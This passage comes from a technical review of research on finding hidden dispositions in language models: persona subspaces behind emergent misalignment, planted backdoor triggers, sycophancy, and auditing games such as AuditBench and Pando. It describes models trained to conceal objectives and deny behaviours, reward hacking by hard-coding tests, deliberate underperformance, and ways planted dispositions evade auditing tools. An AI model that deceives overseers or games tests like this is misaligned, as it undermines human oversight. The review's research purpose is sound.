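They also write that random representations encode no linguistic property by construction, but this may not be true of a network with random weights. A more important limitation is that the evidence measures how well a frozen representation suits a task the experimenter chose, and does not directly show which of two rules a network would tend to learn when both fit the same examples. An experimenter could compare the evidence for each rule's labels on items where the rules disagree, but fine-tuning may change the representation.

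### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it returns thousands of features and researchers have to decide which mean anything. They usually automate this with a language model, which reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short explanation of the feature. The model then sees new passages with some words marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether the feature is active on those words. If its judgements are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

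Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high automated interpretability score means that the network learned the feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped. As a check, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to about chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

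The scores on random networks may be accurate. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "lion". "The word lion" is a correct explanation of that feature, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

Heap and colleagues found that a different measurement does separate the two cases. For each feature, they calculated the share q of its total activation that falls on each word or word piece, and then the entropy

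H = −Σ q log₂ q

A feature that responds only to "lion" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random networks, it stayed low. Entropy therefore shows a difference between trained and random networks that the interpretability score does not. It is not a direct measure of abstraction, however, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3 bits.

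Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, what activated each feature was random, apart from a learned threshold. In a third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders:

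| Measure | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a chosen fact through the features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions in the version with limited movement are not fully random, because they still have plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value. That is far above the similarity of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in the 2,304-dimensional space of the main model tested. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test because their directions can't change.

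Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features (almost all among the most common), and the fourth recovered 43%. This matters for latent dispositions because autoencoders are most likely to miss features that stand for rare situations.

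The features also depend on the autoencoder's own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights, and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if it and its counterpart were similar both in what activated them and in the direction they added. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in a small Pythia model and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Features were more consistent across seeds in an older type of autoencoder, and less consistent in autoencoders with more features.

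Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so they were not all noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model represents. If an auditor finds no feature for deception in one dictionary, a dictionary trained from another seed might still contain one.

### A persona subspace taken from the model before fine-tuning

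Nadaf used interventions to test whether emergent misalignment depends on something the model already represents. The method needs no autoencoder. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first generated responses under a neutral instruction. It then processed each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the wording of the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from what the instruction implied about the speaker.

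Nadaf averaged this difference over each response and, for each of four subjects, kept the four directions that accounted for most of it. A set of directions like this spans a subspace, a small slice of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. If u₁ to u₄ are perpendicular directions of length 1 for one subject and v₁ to v₄ are those for another, their overlap is

¼ · Σ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all sixteen pairs. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, if they are random. The measured average was 0.513, which is 657 times the random value.

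The factor of 657 is less impressive than it looks, because a model's activations do not spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions, so almost any two meaningful contrasts will overlap more than random subspaces do. Contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped across subjects even more, at 0.801. Comparing the shared persona subspace with those for style and topic is more useful. It overlapped only 0.182 with the shared style subspace and 0.097 with the one for topic, so it is mostly something other than style or topic.

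#### Removing it during fine-tuning

Nadaf saved the subspace before training any misaligned model, so the later results could not influence the choice of directions. The main experiment removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. At three of the model's 48 layers, every activation a became

a − Σ (uⱼ · a) uⱼ

which deletes the part of a that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, over 83 groups of test questions. With the subspace removed, the rate was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%.

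The random control rules out the possibility that any such deletion would have prevented misalignment, but it does not match the persona subspace in how much of the activations it deletes. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a few random directions hold only about a thousandth of an activation's squared length on average, so deleting them barely disturbs the network. Directions that the model relies on probably hold much more. Nadaf acknowledges this mismatch but did not run a control with directions that the model uses equally heavily. The deletion might also have damaged the model's general habit of behaving like an assistant, since the subspace partly overlaps with a known direction for that habit. When Nadaf excluded this direction from the deletion, the misalignment rate was still 0.0%.

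A more serious problem is that the deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf had required in advance that the model's score for giving the trained kind of bad advice fall by no more than five points, but it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned to give bad advice on the training subject, it is not surprising that it gave none on other subjects.

Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject may itself be part of the disposition that the subspace carries. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which one general feature supplied most of the change on medical questions. In that calculation, however, blocking the general feature would have left a narrow one, which training would eventually have used. In the real model, training used no such alternative. Perhaps the model had no usable feature for recklessness on a single subject,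 or perhaps the deletion left it unable to represent any bad character. Testing whether the model could still play a villain on request would help decide between these explanations, but Nadaf did not run that test on this model.

#### Adding it to the original model

The opposite experiment avoids this problem because it involves no fine-tuning. Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model while it answered questions. As the strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. A random direction of equal size produced no misalignment at any strength.

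This is good evidence that the original model already had a representation that can make it misbehave on many subjects. That may not be very surprising, though, because the subspace came from the contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker. Adding it probably works much like an instruction to be reckless, which any capable language model can follow. The link to emergent misalignment depends more on the removal experiments.

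That link appeared weaker when Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and deleted the subspace only while it was answering. Misalignment fell by 36.0% (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%), whereas deleting a random subspace made almost no difference. The fine-tuned model therefore does use the subspace, but most of its misalignment remains without it. Deletion while answering may be a weaker intervention than deletion throughout training, or the model may produce the same behaviour in other ways.

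Nadaf also used injection to check whether a repair had worked. After editing a misaligned model's weights to clear the subspace, Nadaf measured how strong an injection it took to make misaligned answers more likely again. The edited model needed no stronger an injection than the unedited one. The required strength is a useful measure of a latent disposition, since two models can both behave well on ordinary questions while one is much closer to misbehaving.

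#### How far the result generalises

Nadaf, the paper's sole author, tested only one model, with 14 billion weights, and one method of fine-tuning. Nadaf cites a partial replication by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt, who removed a persona direction during fine-tuning at two other model sizes and also saw misalignment fall. But when they pushed a 7-billion-weight model away from the direction instead of deleting it, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, which they attribute to training compensating for the push. The method is not yet a dependable safeguard, because its effect depends on such details.

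The model had also been through instruction tuning, so Nadaf cannot tell whether the subspace came from pretraining or from instruction tuning. The subspace is innate only in the sense that it existed before the bad fine-tuning.

### Persona features and the text that activates them

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to look for similar structure in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice and, separately, on good advice about the same subject. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more active they were in the misaligned version than in the one trained on good advice, so that changes due only to the subject would mostly cancel out. The features that became more active included ones labelled as sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "uncensored" assistant.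 Features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active.

They chose about 30 candidate features per model by reading the labels, and added each one to the activations of a well-behaved model. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on bad advice. But only a fifth of the candidates had a clear effect, and the features that had changed most during fine-tuning were no more likely to have one. An auditor who looked only for the largest changes inside a model could therefore pick features that have little to do with the problem.

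Their random control is stricter than Nadaf's. In three of the models, they also tested 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. At their best settings, these features led to misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by their labels. This is some evidence in favour of the labels, although they were often wrong about what a feature could cause, and autoencoders can get high scores even on random networks.

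To find out where the features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the effective features. The top documents included recurring stories about villains and domination. The web documents were a stand-in for the models' pretraining text, which the developers have not published. The ranking shows what kind of writing activates the features, but it doesn't show that such writing created them.

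They then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, which did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. So the villainous content was not enough without the question-and-answer format or some other property of machine-written text. Perhaps a model can learn to continue a story about a villain without changing how it answers as an assistant.

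### Planted triggers that reuse existing parts

Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to draw on representations the model already has. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found something similar for a trigger planted during pretraining. They studied the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The developers had trained these models to switch from English to French or German after certain sequences of three Latin words. The behaviour is harmless, but the design resembles that of a dangerous hidden trigger.

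To find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect, the experimenters gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger of the same length. They then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first piece of the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally control the output language, they did the same without any trigger, comparing passages in French or German with passages in English. They kept the ten most influential heads from each search and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. If n heads appear in both lists, the index is

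n / (20 − n)

The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so about three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give less than 0.01.

Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German passages. In the two larger models it had no clear effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it. The overlap in heads is clear for both languages, but the evidence that the models depend on those heads is much stronger for German.

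The overlap suggests that proposed defences that look for unusual activity inside a model could miss a trigger that works through ordinary parts. Information that a trigger was present formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, so it might be easier to detect there. But the experimenters knew the triggers in advance. Someone who examined the language heads without that knowledge would find heads that control language, as in any multilingual model. It is also unknown whether a trigger for harmful behaviour would reuse existing parts to the same extent.

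### Base models and aligned models compared

Nadaf could not say whether the persona subspace dates from pretraining. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, addressed this kind of question for a different behaviour. They gave five base models and their aligned versions multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", distracting facts, wrong worked examples or a fake earlier answer from the assistant. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but followed the cue when it was present.

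Four of the five base models hardly ever flipped. The Llama base model flipped 11 times, while its aligned version flipped about 5,950 times. The exception was Qwen, whose base model flipped more often than its aligned version. This may be because Qwen's developers had used aligned models to select and write some of its pretraining data, but the comparison cannot test that explanation.

A base model might still represent the cue in a way that later training could exploit. To check this, the experimenters recorded which questions made the aligned model flip, and trained a probe to identify those questions from the base model's activations. They report the result as an AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a question on which the aligned model flipped, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.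 Since the questions that caused flips might simply have been harder, they also ran the probe on the same questions with the cue removed. The averages for the four families other than Qwen were:

| Cue | Aligned model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit suggestion of an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Five other cues (average) | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning strengthened the signal three- to fivefold and changed its direction. The size of that increase depends on an uneven comparison, because they subtracted the effect of question difficulty only for the base models. If we measure both sets of models from 0.5, the signal for explicit suggestions is only about 1.7 times as strong in the aligned models (0.33 against 0.20), while for the other five cues it is nearly six times as strong. Explicit suggestions are the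 cue closest to everyday sycophancy, and for them the base models already contained a good deal of the information, although it almost never affected their behaviour.

The aligned models use the directions the experimenters found. Subtracting a direction from the activations corrected 7% to 20% of the flipped answers, compared with less than 5% for a random direction of the same strength. Most flips remain unexplained, just as deleting the persona subspace from a finished model left most of its misalignment in place. The directions for different cues were often unrelated, even when the behaviours looked alike. In Llama, the direction for accepting a user's suggestion pointed partly opposite to the one for sticking to a fake earlier answer.

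Pretraining may similarly supply some of the information in the persona subspace, and instruction tuning may then make the subspace stronger or easier to use. Repeating Nadaf's extraction on the base model and on versions saved during instruction tuning would test this.

### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Forecasting* that how badly a model behaves before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of whether it will behave worse afterwards. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded whether each of 16 kinds of bad behaviour became clearly more common. They tried to predict this from how often the original model chose the bad option on 200 multiple-choice questions. This forecast had an AUROC of 0.410, slightly worse than guessing.

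Although they call this measurement a "base-model probe", it uses no activations, so the result is evidence about behavioural tests rather than about reading a model's internals. It fits the earlier finding that models with equal scores can learn very different things. The "base model" is whatever model they were about to fine-tune, including finished assistants such as GPT-4.1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that models that gave more bad answers before fine-tuning were slightly less likely to count as having become worse, perhaps because they had less room to get worse.

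Reading the training data worked much better. Chen and colleagues had a language model inspect each dataset and rate how consistently the data pushed towards a given bad behaviour and how broadly it pushed towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each behaviour had emerged in other runs and with the target model's starting score. It reached an AUROC of 0.801 on unseen models and datasets. Leading language models asked to forecast directly from a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The outcomes were all multiple-choice scores, so the forecasts may not carry over to open conversation.

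Activations contain information about what fine-tuning will change, but existing results mostly concern which questions the model will answer badly. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations for each test question before fine-tuning and measured the squared length of each activation along 150 random directions. A linear model used these 150 numbers to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning on bad data. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness across held-out questions. Activations from the pretrained model worked as well as those from the instruction-tuned one, so some of the relevant structure probably predates instruction tuning.

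It is less clear whether this reveals anything specific to the model. Activations contain the subject of a question, and some subjects are more likely to get harmful answers than others, so a predictor given only the wording might do nearly as well. The linear model was also trained on answers given after fine-tuning, so an auditor could use it as an early warning only if a predictor fitted to one fine-tuning run also worked for another. The same applies to the probes that Gupta and colleagues trained on base models, because the labels came from the aligned versions.

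Nadaf made a forecast that needs no results from finished models. For each test question, let M be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. If u is the direction in which the first training step would move the weights, then

R = ∇M · u

gives the rate at which that step would begin to favour the misaligned answer. R is closely related to the tangent kernel and is available before any weight has changed. Across questions, R had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far M actually moved, even after 375 steps. This is a surprisingly long reach for a linear approximation.

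However, R mostly picked out questions whose answers shift easily under any fine-tuning. On 69% of question groups, it was higher for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7% of the total. On a version of R that ignores step size, harmless conversation scored higher than insecure code (0.0233 against 0.0192). A developer who used these scores to choose between the two datasets would have rejected the harmless one.

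Reading the data gives some idea of whether a dataset will cause trouble, while activations and gradients help identify the questions on which the trouble would appear. Chen and colleagues describe an attempt by Mengru Wang and colleagues to use activations to choose data as well. The method averages a model's representations of a candidate dataset and injects the result into the model before training. Chen and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because many of their target models were proprietary and outsiders could not access their activations.

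## Audits of models with planted dispositions

Methods for finding hidden dispositions are hard to judge on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of what they should find. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one team train a known disposition into a model. Other people or AI agents, who don't know what it is, then try to find it with a specified set of tools.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as exploiting systematic biases in reward models (the models that score answers during reinforcement learning) while concealing this aim. Three of the four human teams that investigated it found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski,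 Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the techniques included sparse autoencoders. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The Marks game shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how reliably. If each team had an even chance, at least three of the four would still succeed 31% of the time. The organisers also can't repeat a game with people who have learned the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents. One agent builds tests for a behaviour a researcher names, and it distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Another, which searches without a named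 target, found seven of ten planted behaviours but also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, while others appear only in a particular context. One version gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

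The experimenters planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that revealed the behaviour in PRISM-4. These documents describe the behaviour instead of demonstrating it, but the model adopts it when told it is PRISM-4.

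The resulting models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The experimenters used an automated red-teamer to collect such admissions and a language model to rewrite them without the revealing content. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that also uses the original admissions as examples of what not to write. This reduced admissions further. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing admissions give 56 models. There are also versions built on Qwen 3 14B, from the model family that Kane and colleagues later used to test limited-parameter fine-tuning.

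The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. It ran 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools. Allowing ten guesses makes the scoring generous. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms.

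Three of the black-box tools change how the agent can prompt the target:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the beginning of the target's reply.
- User sampling makes the target write the next user's message instead of its own.
- Text completion removes the chat format, so that the target simply continues a piece of text.

Each of these had a scaffolded version, in which an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them and returned the results. A fourth tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teamer.

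The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The steering tools added a direction associated with honesty or with admitting to hidden behaviour to the model's activations. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce if they were the final activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

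| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Scaffolding greatly improved tools that had been useless without it. The main reason seems to be that the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often chose an opening that the target would probably have written anyway. The ranking therefore partly measures how well Haiku handles each tool, and a more capable agent might need less help.

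Some tools hindered the agent's audits. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's transcripts led it to spend time on possibilities such as self-preservation. With the transcripts, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found an attachment to animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

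### How the training method changed the ranking

White-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model, those trained on documents and then on rewritten answers. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%.

| How the behaviour was planted | How admissions were suppressed | Average effect of the white-box tools (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers | +6.7 |
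| Transcripts | Rewritten answers | About 0 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

The gains and losses almost cancel, so the average white-box tool made practically no difference across all 56 models. This is largely because honesty steering lowered the average. The other four tools averaged about 38.5%, three percentage points better than chat alone.

The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, depended even more on the training method. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with rewritten answers and 82.6% on those with KTO. The overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% for the models trained on transcripts. Document training teaches a model to continue texts about PRISM-4's hidden behaviour, and the tool works by having the model continue texts, so it may be recovering the training documents more than the disposition.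 An auditor could not count on this with a disposition acquired by accident, because the model's training data would probably not contain thousands of documents describing it.

Models trained on transcripts and then with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2%. On these models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points.

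Tools helped the agent audit one document-trained model whose scepticism of AI regulation appeared only in discussions of specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this scepticism in one run out of 16. Sparse autoencoders returned features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

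The agent sometimes had useful evidence but still guessed wrong. For a model that cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder returned features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions of that model trained on rewritten answers, because the target wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

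### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

If asking a model about its disposition would reveal it, a white-box tool that finds it adds nothing. AuditBench reduces this problem by training models not to disclose their behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls it more precisely by specifying how each model describes itself.

The study used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input has ten named fields. In one scenario, the fields describe a car and the model decides whether to buy it. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields, such as "yes if the price is low and the colour is red". A third of the models learned only to give the answer, a third also learned to give a true explanation, and a third also learned to give a false explanation that cites fields the rule does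 not use.

Each auditor, again a language model, received ten inputs with the audited model's answers and proposed a rule. A second language model then applied the rule to 90 other inputs. Some auditors also received the audited model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation trained (%) | True explanation (%) | False explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
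| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, gave the best results. The other white-box tools made little difference in any condition.

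Gradients probably help because they measure what affects the answer. Let

Δ(x) = score for "yes" − score for "no"

on input x. The gradient method calculates how sensitive Δ is to the numbers that encode each field. A field that the rule ignores should have little effect on Δ, even if the network represents it clearly. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from whether a field was part of the rule. For relevance patching the share was about 56%, for gradients 19%, and for the logit lens only 2%. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field it was, whatever the rule. In this respect the logit lens is like a probe, and gradients are more like an intervention.

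*Pando* also gives an upper limit on how much a white-box tool can improve the best possible predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the model's answer beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already provide. If the tool provides no new information, the gain is zero. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.

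This limit applies to an auditor who makes perfect use of the evidence, which the language models did not. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that generates decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. Without access to the network or its explanations, the program scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It almost matched relevance patching when the explanations were false, and it did about as well as gradients in all three conditions. Part of the white-box advantage may therefore come from compensating for a language model's poor reasoning about ten examples. However, the program had an unusual advantage because it knew that the rule was a decision tree.

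The white-box tools helped more with naming the fields in the rule. On a score that combines missed fields and false alarms, relevance patching reached 78.4% for models without explanations, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. For rules with four fields, however, no auditor predicted the answers much better than chance, with scores between 57% and 61%. Knowing which fields matter is not enough to predict a model's behaviour without also knowing the thresholds and how the fields combine.

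### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The main objection to all this evidence is that planted dispositions may be unusually easy to find. Researchers typically plant them by fine-tuning a finished model on a small dataset about a single subject, which can leave traces that ordinary training would not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five positions:

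d = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

Even on unrelated text, d often clearly identified the planted subject, which suggests that fine-tuning affected more than that subject. When the experimenters translated d into words for a model trained on false facts about baking, the resulting words included "culinary". Adding a multiple of d to the activations made models write text that resembled their fine-tuning data, even in response to unrelated requests.

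An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Removing d made models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation.

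Weights can contain traces too. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original, and calculates how strongly the change acts on each word piece in the vocabulary. These raw scores are of little use, because two harmless fine-tunes of the same model produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardises each score against several harmless fine-tunes:

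z = (score in the suspect − average score in harmless models) / standard deviation in harmless models

For all 14 ordinary triggers planted in two small models, the word piece with the highest z was part of the trigger phrase. The method does not require running the suspect model. The evidence comes from one author, an artificial task and models with at most about half a billion weights, and Khilar shows that a saboteur who knows the method can defeat it. The trace is also not what makes the trigger work, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

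Both methods need a copy of the model from before the disposition appeared. A developer has one for anything that arises in fine-tuning. For a disposition that arises in pretraining, the only earlier versions are the random starting weights and checkpoints from the same run, and those checkpoints differ from the final model in almost everything they have learned. An auditor outside the company may have no earlier version at all. The objection also applies to the work on persona features, because those experiments used narrow fine-tuning too.

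### Making the planted behaviour more realistic

Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. This simple remedy has not proved reliable, however, because it sometimes also stopped the model from learning the intended behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues tested it with 61 models of about a billion weights each. They planted one of three harmless habits in each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. For each habit, they used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the resulting models showed the habit about equally often. Otherwise, a tool may do better on one model only because that model's habit is stronger.

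Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not consistently help. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about equally easy in four. Szablewski and colleagues used far more unrelated data than the smallest amount that had worked for Minder's group, so too little mixing does not explain the difference in results.

Two other methods had a clearer effect. In the first, which the experimenters call integrated training, they went back to an original stage of the model's training and made some of its data consistent with the habit. That stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In the second, distillation, a different model learns from ordinary responses written by a model with the habit.

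| How the model acquired the habit | Average success of activation oracles (%) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1 |
| Integrated training | 10.8 |
| Distillation, average over all trained teachers | 16.3 |
| Distillation from a teacher given DPO after its normal training | 6.0 |

Audits of conventional model organisms can thus greatly overstate how well a tool works, even when the behaviour is equally strong. This may be because a distilled model learns from responses in its teacher's usual style, without the odd style of a specially written dataset. But integrated training changed only one late stage, so the experiment did not test dispositions from pretraining, which Szablewski and colleagues expect to be even harder to detect. Their models were also very small, and the habits were simpler than deception or deliberate underperformance.

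Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted dispositions are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem. This seems right for tools that depend on traces of fine-tuning, but less certain for sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually train these on the original model, so they may have no feature for a disposition planted afterwards but have one for a disposition the original model already had.

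Behaviours that nobody planted are a more direct test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours in open models and investigated each one by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, answering that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9 when it returned 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs apparently caused the mistake, since the model made it only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

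The experimenters then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language did not improve its predictions, although similar tools had helped in games with planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In their natural cases, where the behaviour had not been planted, the cause was part of the prompt. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

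This result supports the objection but does not settle it, because the agent already knew the behaviour and had to predict its cause, whereas in an auditing game the behaviour is unknown. A tool could be poor at explaining a known mistake and still be good at showing where to look for an unknown disposition.

Auditing games also leave out dispositions that are not yet active during the audit. Security researchers have planted dispositions that appear only after the model is fine-tuned or compressed.

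### A reward seeker that looked aligned

Another way to make a model organism realistic is to let the disposition develop during ordinary training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic took a model of the same class as the company's large Opus models and gave it extensive reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's own training tasks. They chose tasks on which they knew a model could score highly by cheating. They consider the result a plausible example of what a real training run might produce if the developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

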